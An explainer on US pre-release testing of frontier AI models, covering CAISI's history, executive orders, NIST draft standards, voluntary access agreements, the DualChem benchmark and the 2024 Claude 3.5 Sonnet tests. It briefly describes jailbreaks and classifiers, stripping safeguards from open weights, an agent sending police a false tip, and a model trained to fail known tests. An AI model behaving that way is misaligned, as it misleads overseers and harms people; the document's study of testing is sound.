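# Testing AI models before release in the United States: federal standards, voluntary review and cybersecurity oversight

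## What testing-based oversight is and which agencies carry it out

Testing-based oversight of artificial intelligence means that a government examines AI models directly, by giving them tasks and recording what they do, and uses the results to advise or decide. In the United States it mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its central practice is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it. A small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does most of this work. The unit began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed again in autumn 2026, as CAISSI. The National Security Agency and several other bodies have also been involved since June 2026.

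Testing-based oversight is meant to let officials learn what an AI model can do before the public has access to it. The private company that trains the model knows its abilities first. After release, anyone with an account can use the model, including criminals and foreign intelligence services, so testing that starts then is already late. Officials can start earlier only if the company gives them access.

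The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI testing to car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Federal testers also test AI models and have published some of the results, but no federal law requires a model to pass any of the tests.

### From a principle to a legal duty

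People often confuse several different things when they argue about AI oversight, and an invented example can help separate them. Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron and plans to sell access to it next month.

"Heron should be secure" is a principle that nearly everyone will agree with, but nobody can use it to tell whether Heron is good enough. A standard turns the principle into a procedure that two teams could follow to get comparable results. It might require testers to give a model 50 programs with known flaws, allow it the same amount of time and computing power on each, and report how many it breaks into. In the test, testers carry out that procedure on Heron. If Heron breaks into 31 of the 50 programs, that result is a measurement. Whether 31 is too many is a separate judgement, which the company's executives make when they decide about the release. They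 may launch on schedule, add filters, offer Heron to banks and hospitals first, or shelve it.

Congress could create a legal duty by passing a law with a penalty for violations. The law could require the company to report the model's score of 31, or go much further and forbid the release of any model that scores above 25. People who call for "mandatory testing" may mean either kind of law.

Federal law does not require a model to pass a test before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking skills. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the review as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CAISI could not impose such a requirement either, because it has no power to issue regulations,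 according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Officials would therefore learn of Heron's score of 31 only if the company shared it or gave them access to the model, and the score would have no automatic consequence. Steptoe does see an indirect way for a test to lead to a duty. If a federal evaluation exposed a risk that existing law already covers, the regulator in charge of that law could act on it.

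### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Testers can examine the same model for very different things. A capability test measures what Heron can do without safeguards. The ideal version for this test lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because testers could mistake a refusal for an inability. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

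Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account controls that keep users from harmful capabilities. Testers check them by posing as users of the customer version and trying to get past its defences. Heron might be able to break into 31 programs and still refuse almost everyone who asks. A company that sells access to such a model relies on its safeguards to keep customers from using that ability. If the company publishes Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download the model and modify it, which can remove those safeguards. For open-weight models, capability results are therefore more informative than safeguard results. The Chinese models that CAISI assessed in 2026 include two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the second of which NIST includes in a list of the centre's work.

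Tests of behaviour check what a model does unprompted. They matter most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose testers ask Heron to book a flight. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to read the whole record of its steps. There is still no standard process for doing this, even for simple errands. Outside the laboratory, an agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

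Behaviour is the hardest of these to turn into a standard, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should refrain from doing during a task such as booking a flight. A hacking test has an obvious success condition, which is whether the model gets into the system.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Federal involvement began in 2023, when leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department and follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, legally required developers of certain "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These are large general-purpose models that could also be used to cause serious harm. The reports had to cover red-teaming, which means deliberately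 attacking a model to find its flaws.

The requirement's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Covington's law firm note *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) predicted that most AI systems would fall outside the requirement, because it covered only models that posed a "serious risk" to security and also met certain technical criteria. If Heron had met those conditions, its developer would have had to hand over the result of 31 out of 50, but could still have launched the model the next day.

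The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats considered it important.

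Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to submit test results. The White House explained its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), which described the order as "onerous and unnecessary government control". Another order that month, available as the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to draft an action plan.

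The institute survived, though Axios reported that it had narrowly escaped major cuts. As late as 29 May 2025, its expected new name still included "Safety". The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory", which seems fair.

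The administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 set out a fuller mandate. The policy database AGORA reproduces it as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" aims to make testing an ordinary tool of government. It recommends that NIST and CAISI publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, and that CAISI convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. It also recommends that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation fund testbeds in fields such as farming and transport, and that regulators, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

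Another part, on national security, calls for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier systems, in partnership with their developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The argument for testing American models first is that the United States is ahead, so adversaries will soon have whatever capabilities these models have now. CAISI also examines foreign models for backdoors, and Chinese ones for Communist Party talking points. All these passages are recommendations to agencies, and none requires a company to submit a model.

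CAISI got its third name after Trump ordered the executive branch in late September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the same meaning that federal statute gives the old one. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The mandate on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

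The centre is easy to rename partly because no statute establishes it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the centre lacked permanent legal standing and that draft bills to grant it had not passed.

### What moving from safety to security changed

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, describes an apparent shift from "AI safety" to "AI security." Its example of safety is building human values into AI systems, and its example of security is protecting those systems from outside attack. The paper is right about the direction of the shift, but its security example fits only part of what CAISI does. Much of CAISI's work is about people using a capable model to attack something else, which the institute was already interested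 in before 2025. Tom's Hardware concluded that the institute's core function, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed largely the same through the first renaming.

Other parts of the mandate changed more. The old institute's remit included transparency, robustness and reliability. The present mandate narrows the tests to "demonstrable risks" to national security and adds two tasks with a competitive purpose: tracking how American models compare with foreign ones, and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. The administration's Action Plan also proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and gives lower priority to consumer protection, privacy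 and civil rights.

Some safety research survived under the new heading. The Action Plan recommends a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help. But the centre's testing mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only for adversaries' systems, and lists capability as the concern for American models. The gap is awkward in a year when American companies have disclosed that their own models were involved in cyberattacks.

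### Why Mythos put cybersecurity first

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder do something the software's makers did not intend, and exploiting it means building a working attack. The announcement alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

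The previous summer's Action Plan had warned that better coding skills would make AI more useful for both cyber offence and defence. Mythos was a concrete example, and its own developer thought it unwise to release the model generally. According to CIO Dive, its debut forced the administration to consider a role in evaluation that it had rejected in January 2025. By early May, the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review before release, but the order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary.

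Early testing also suits cyber capability better than most other risks, because defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws. A few weeks of access before release can therefore help them find and repair some of those flaws. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's approach to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and are covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.

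The priority given to cybersecurity narrows the June order's coverage. Its central category, the "covered frontier model", includes only models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. If Heron had mediocre hacking ability but expert-level knowledge of dangerous pathogens, it would fall outside the category, and the biological risk would be left to CAISI's separate voluntary testing.

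### Who does what

The administration finished the detailed framework for the new review in August 2026 but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order and the agencies' own descriptions of their work are therefore the clearest sources on which agency does what.

NIST, which includes CAISI, develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. NIST's work on AI extends well beyond security. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a NIST evaluation programme that starts with models for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The June order gives NIST's director a consulting role in the review of frontier models.

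CAISI is the companies' main point of contact for testing. It negotiates the voluntary agreements that give the government access to models, leads the unclassified evaluations and assesses foreign systems. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that federal offices may buy. The June order nevertheless does not mention CAISI by name.

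In the classified part, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The NSA's AI Security Center also works with companies to protect data centres and advanced AI technology, under a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026.

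The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian agencies must follow but which do not apply to AI developers. The June order also assigns it to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

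The Treasury secretary shares responsibility with the NSA and CISA for designing the voluntary review. The secretary also leads the creation of a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, has a coordinating role. The director advises on CISA's directives, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the NSA's designations, but the order doesn't assign the office any tests. The office may have more influence over the testers than this role suggests. CNA, citing a report by The Information, said that around April 2026 Lutnick invited the director, Sean Cairncross, and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage CAISI.

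## How federal standards turn principles into tests

NIST's guidance on AI starts with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a hospital that buys a chatbot. The framework contains no tests, partly because it has to suit such different organisations. An organisation that wants a test has to work through several more specific documents, most of them still drafts, and then find a test or build one.

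### Following one requirement down to a test

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sorts AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation decides who is responsible for the risks of its AI and what policies they follow (Govern). It works out what the system is for, who could misuse it, what harm could follow and how much risk it will accept (Map). It tests for those risks (Measure) and decides what to do about the results, which can mean not releasing the system (Manage). NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories. Each subcategory describes a single outcome. For example, one subcategory of Measure is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience.

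That is about as close as the framework gets to a cyber test, and it doesn't specify which attacks to try or what to measure.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that broke into 31 of 50 programs, wants to show that "the system resists misuse for cyberattack". The developer first has to describe a specific risk, such as a customer with basic programming skills who reads about a new flaw in hospital software and asks Heron for working attack code before the hospital installs the fix. NIST's draft guidance for this step, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, is mainly for the company that first develops a model. It covers threat modelling (working out who might misuse the model and how), evaluation, release, monitoring and disclosure.

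The developer next chooses what to measure. It needs to know how often Heron helps, whether the help works, and how much closer the help brings the customer to an attack. The refusal rate alone is misleading. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly but be useless to the hospital's own security staff, who need to ask many of the same questions. A low refusal rate also overstates the danger of a model that agrees to help but writes broken code.

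*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark from outside government, tries to measure all of these. It divides each of 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities into three phases, making 1,290 tasks in total. The model first analyses the security problem, then writes a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw), and finally writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack). A "Task Weaponization Score" estimates how much a response reduces the work that remains before someone could misuse it. For a smaller set of tasks, the benchmark includes environments that run the model's code, so a tester can check whether it works. The paper found that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

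Suppose Heron produces working exploits in 43 of the 430 exploit tasks. For anyone to repeat the test, the developer's record would need to give Heron's version, the date, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts per task and the scoring method. NIST's draft guidance on this kind of testing is AI 800-2, which CAISI wrote for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testing firms. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The executives then use Heron's result in the Manage function. They might tighten the filters and rerun the test, or sell the full version only to security staff whose identity they have checked.

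This chain has a gap at the word "resists". A benchmark sends the model fixed questions, while a real attacker who gets a refusal will reword the request and try again. AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, also leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, as well as the interpretation of results. So the most developed guidance would help Heron's developer count exploits in a repeatable way, but not decide how hard testers should try to get past the safeguards.

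### What is final and what is still a draft

The framework is a final text, and so is the supplement on generative AI that NIST added in July 2024. But NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries a notice that the agency is revising the 2023 version, as the AI Action Plan had recommended. The more specific documents are at earlier stages:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
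| AI 800-1 | Second public draft, January 2025 | How developers manage the risk of misuse |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Initial preliminary draft, December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments | How organisations handle cyber risks that involve AI |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Concept paper, August 2025; annotated outline, January 2026 | Security controls for AI systems |
| AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026 | How to run and report automated benchmarks |
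| AI 200-2 | Initial public draft, August 2026 | How organisations design their own AI evaluations |
| Agent standards | Early consultation and a concept paper | Identity, security and interoperability of agents |

The names can be confusing because NIST has put "SI" into the titles of continuing projects since the September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence", but has left already published documents unchanged. The draft Cyber AI Profile is therefore on a NIST page called *Cyber SI Profile*.

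That profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the profile as a layer of AI considerations on top of the framework's outcomes. For example, an organisation that already keeps a list of its software might add its AI models. NIST focuses the profile on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Heron's developer could use it to protect the model's weights from thieves, and the hospital could use it to prepare for attackers who have a similar model, but neither could use it to measure how capable Heron is.

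The overlays are closer to a checklist. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which are specific protections such as limits on who can log in to a system. An overlay adapts selected controls from the catalogue to one type of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, the project will cover five uses: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security for AI developers. It will address components such as training data and model weights.

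NIST's work on the overlays has been slow. It planned to release a public draft of the first one early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In October 2026, the project page had only the concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay. The overlays are also supposed to draw on AI 800-1, which the page still listed as a draft 21 months after its second version came out.

Work on agents is newer still. CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists its concerns as interoperability, identity and security. CAISI planned listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education, and another NIST centre published a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act, according to the law firm Pillsbury.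 Such standards could help a bank identify which agent has logged in and who authorised it, but they would not help it judge whether the agent might do something harmful after logging in.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring its guidance. A voluntary standard becomes binding when someone with the power to enforce it, such as Congress or a large customer, makes compliance a condition of something else. The clearest examples are NIST's older cybersecurity standards.

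The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the standards under it require civilian agencies to apply the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to their own systems. The AI overlays could eventually become mandatory for federal AI systems in the same way, but for now NIST presents them as optional, and organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find useful.

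Contracts can extend a standard to private organisations. Defence contracts commonly require the contractor to follow SP 800-171, NIST's security standard for sensitive government information on private systems. A contractor that claims payment while ignoring the requirement risks a case under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The settlement included no finding of liability. The university's legal exposure came from its contracts, since NIST had no authority over it.

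AI procurement has started to move in the same direction. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into contracts. According to NIST, CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration covers USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try AI models. An agency that writes a test into a purchase contract could refuse to buy a model that does badly, though the developer could still sell it to other buyers.

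Auditors also need written criteria, and a NIST document can supply them. This matters more as states and companies add outside audits. In court, a standard can help show whether a company took reasonable care. Texas's 2025 AI statute goes further by protecting a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI supplement or a comparable framework.

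A law firm and an accounting firm expect the Cyber AI Profile to have similar effects. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs who assess a company's diligence, and KPMG (2026) makes much the same point. Both firms advise companies on compliance, and their predictions are about a preliminary draft. The predictions are plausible, given what happened with the older standards, but a plaintiff would find a final text much easier to use.

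### DualChem, a test built with a company

In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure for public and private customers, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. The partnership began in February 2025 under a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal agency and a company to do research together. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

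DualChem has 600 questions on topics including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. They are realistic questions that an honest chemist and a would-be poisoner might both ask. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could make a good or a bad material. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise from the wording.

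Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Typical accuracy was around 50%, and the best models reached roughly 67%. These scores measure chemical knowledge rather than safety, so a higher-scoring model is more useful to both honest chemists and poisoners.

The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it still answered in most cases. That is not necessarily a failure, because dual-use questions have legitimate uses by definition. The worrying result is that the models' answers did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag's team had expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and low benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case. A model has a weak safeguard if it can label a request as dangerous but doesn't use that label when deciding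 whether to answer.

All these figures come from Scale, and outsiders can't easily check them because the questions are secret. Fenkell defends the secrecy by arguing that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well because they have already seen the questions or close copies of them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers in NIST's new testbed programme for scientific and public safety models also don't see the test data in advance. But secrecy prevents chemists outside the project from pointing out a badly written question or a wrong answer key.

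A question set also has trouble measuring how much a model helps a novice, which is what Scale says it wants to know, because this help, known as uplift, depends on the person as well as the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Scale project, compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often did better alone than with novices, who didn't get the best out of them. A DualChem score could therefore overstate what an untrained person would achieve with the same model. The biology tasks were done on computers, so they too don't show how the novices would have done in a laboratory.

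### Why there is no pass mark

Critics can fairly object that these standards describe a process but don't set a result that a model must achieve. Heron's developer could name a responsible executive, map the hospital attack, run the benchmark properly, record that Heron wrote 43 working exploits, and still release the model without departing from NIST's guidance.

NIST deliberately let each organisation set its own risk tolerance in the 2023 framework, because acceptable risk depends on the setting and the use. An error rate that is a nuisance in a film recommender could kill people in a system that reads X-rays. The draft of AI 200-2 extends this reasoning to tests. It sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

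NIST also has doubts about the measurements. When it announced AI 800-2, it conceded that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge" and that benchmarks can't meet every objective. The trade association SIIA pressed this point harder in response to the first draft of AI 800-1, asking the government to label practices as "aspirational" wherever it could not yet offer technical guidance for carrying them out.

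A fixed pass mark would also become outdated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. A limit based on last year's questions could therefore miss important progress. And if Congress forbade the release of any model that broke into more than 25 of 50 known programs, a developer could train its model to fail on those 50.

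Some commenters on AI 800-2 wanted better measurement first. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on the reliability of agents. An agent that succeeds in eight out of ten attempts gets the same score whether its two failures are harmless or delete a customer's files. A coalition letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praises NIST's effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible and asks it to strengthen and expand the work. Evaluations have to be reproducible before anyone sets a pass mark, because a limit of 25 is meaningless if two competent teams would get 18 and 31 from the same model.

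NIST's case is convincing for most of the organisations that use its framework, because they suffer much of the harm from their own mistakes. It is weaker for frontier models. If Heron helps someone shut down a hospital, the patients suffer the harm and the developer has already collected the subscription fee, so the developer's risk tolerance is a poor guide to what the public would accept. The government has also shown that it can set a threshold when the purpose is narrow enough, as it did for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. However, crossing that threshold only brings a model into a voluntary review.

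NIST could address part of the objection without choosing a number itself. One outcome under Map is that an organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance. If the final version of AI 800-1 recommended that frontier developers publish that limit before testing begins, Heron's executives could still choose a generous limit, but they would have to do so before seeing the 43 exploits.

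## How companies give the government access to unreleased models

Developers give CAISI access to unreleased models under memoranda of understanding, which set out how two parties intend to work together. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these agreements as not legally binding. If Heron's developer signed a similar memorandum and then launched Heron without showing it to CAISI, the government would have no contract to enforce.

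The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements when it announced the latest ones in May 2026, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Outsiders therefore have to rely on NIST's announcements, the companies' statements and the reports on two tests from late 2024 to work out what happens between signing an agreement and releasing a model.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

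The 2024 memoranda gave CAISI access to "major new models" before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate and reduce the models' risks. CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI, the British government's model-testing body, to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not define "major", but the phrase evidently covered some upgrades to existing models, since one of the first tests was of an upgrade to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

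On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. These seem to be the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with those two companies were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* also identifies the renegotiated agreements as the 2024 ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* apparently misread the statement as referring to older deals with the three new partners. Officials did not explain what had changed in the renegotiated agreements, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de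 lansare*.

NIST's own descriptions show a change of emphasis. In 2024 it wrote about safety risks and how to reduce them, while in 2026 it wrote about national security and understanding "the state of international AI competition". In 2026 it also mentioned models with weakened safeguards and tests in classified environments, neither of which appeared in the 2024 announcement. Either could have existed earlier, since press releases leave a lot out.

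The 2026 announcement doesn't mention UK AISI, although Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The administration later dropped a request that American developers not share new models with UK AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

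### Which version the testers receive

A developer can give testers a model in several forms, and the choice affects what they can find out. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so an early version may differ from the one customers get. In their technical report on testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might produce different findings. If Heron's developer trained it for another two weeks after CAISI's test, the score of 31 would describe a version that customers never used.

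The developer also decides whether to leave on the safeguards, which can hide a model's abilities from testers. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem about UK AISI's test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Based on what Anthropic left out of its model card, the post suggested that the British testers probably had very shallow access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Whatever access testers get, users have far more time and can try techniques invented after the test, so they might bring out dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

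In 2026, NIST said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that deeper access has become common. But NIST did not name the companies, and "frequently" does not rule out tests in which CAISI had to work with the customer version.

To test the safeguards themselves, CAISI needs access to the defences the company plans to use, ideally early enough for the company to fix any flaws. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it let CAISI and UK AISI try several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. These filters detect and block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

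Companies can give the government access to a model without handing over its weights. In the 2024 tests, the institutes used the developers' programming interfaces, which let outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The testers used their own isolated virtual computers to run the commands the model proposed. With this kind of access, the weights can stay on the company's servers, but the testers can't study the model's internal workings.

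### Where the tests take place and who joins in

This arrangement is harder to use with classified material. Suppose an Energy Department specialist wants to know whether Heron could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The most informative questions may be classified, in which case the specialist can't send them to a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run somewhere the government has approved for classified information.

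NIST said the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW reported that the new partners' models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording doesn't commit CAISI to doing this for every model. NIST also didn't explain whether a company installs a copy of its model in a government facility or runs it in a secure facility of its own.

The specialist would probably take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 and CAISI chairs. It covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to DataGuidance. The first members included the Defense Department's AI office, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health, Government Technology reported. The Energy Department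 brought in ten of its national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce included participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as the group that will evaluate the companies' models, but NIST says only that evaluators from across government "may participate". A company therefore can't tell from NIST's description who will see its model. A CAISI engineer could test Heron's coding alone, or biologists and intelligence officers from several agencies could examine the model too.

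CAISI also needs test material it doesn't have. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists separate agreements with organisations such as RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share benchmarks it has improved. The DualChem partnership with Scale AI is an agreement of this kind.

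### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

An agreement can lead to government tests of a model before its release. In an early case, CAISI and UK AISI both had access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a "limited period" before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's biological, cyber, and software and AI development capabilities, and of its safeguards.

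The staff began with trial runs on a development set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looked for technical problems that might have lowered the model's performance, and corrected the prompts and software before running the full set of tests. In the final review, they found and fixed a small number of bugs in the test tasks.

For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action. The software then carried out the action in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of time.

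The institutes compared the results with those of models that were already public, namely the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The comparison was meant to show how much the new model might add to what people could already do. These were some of the published scores:

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% |
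| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

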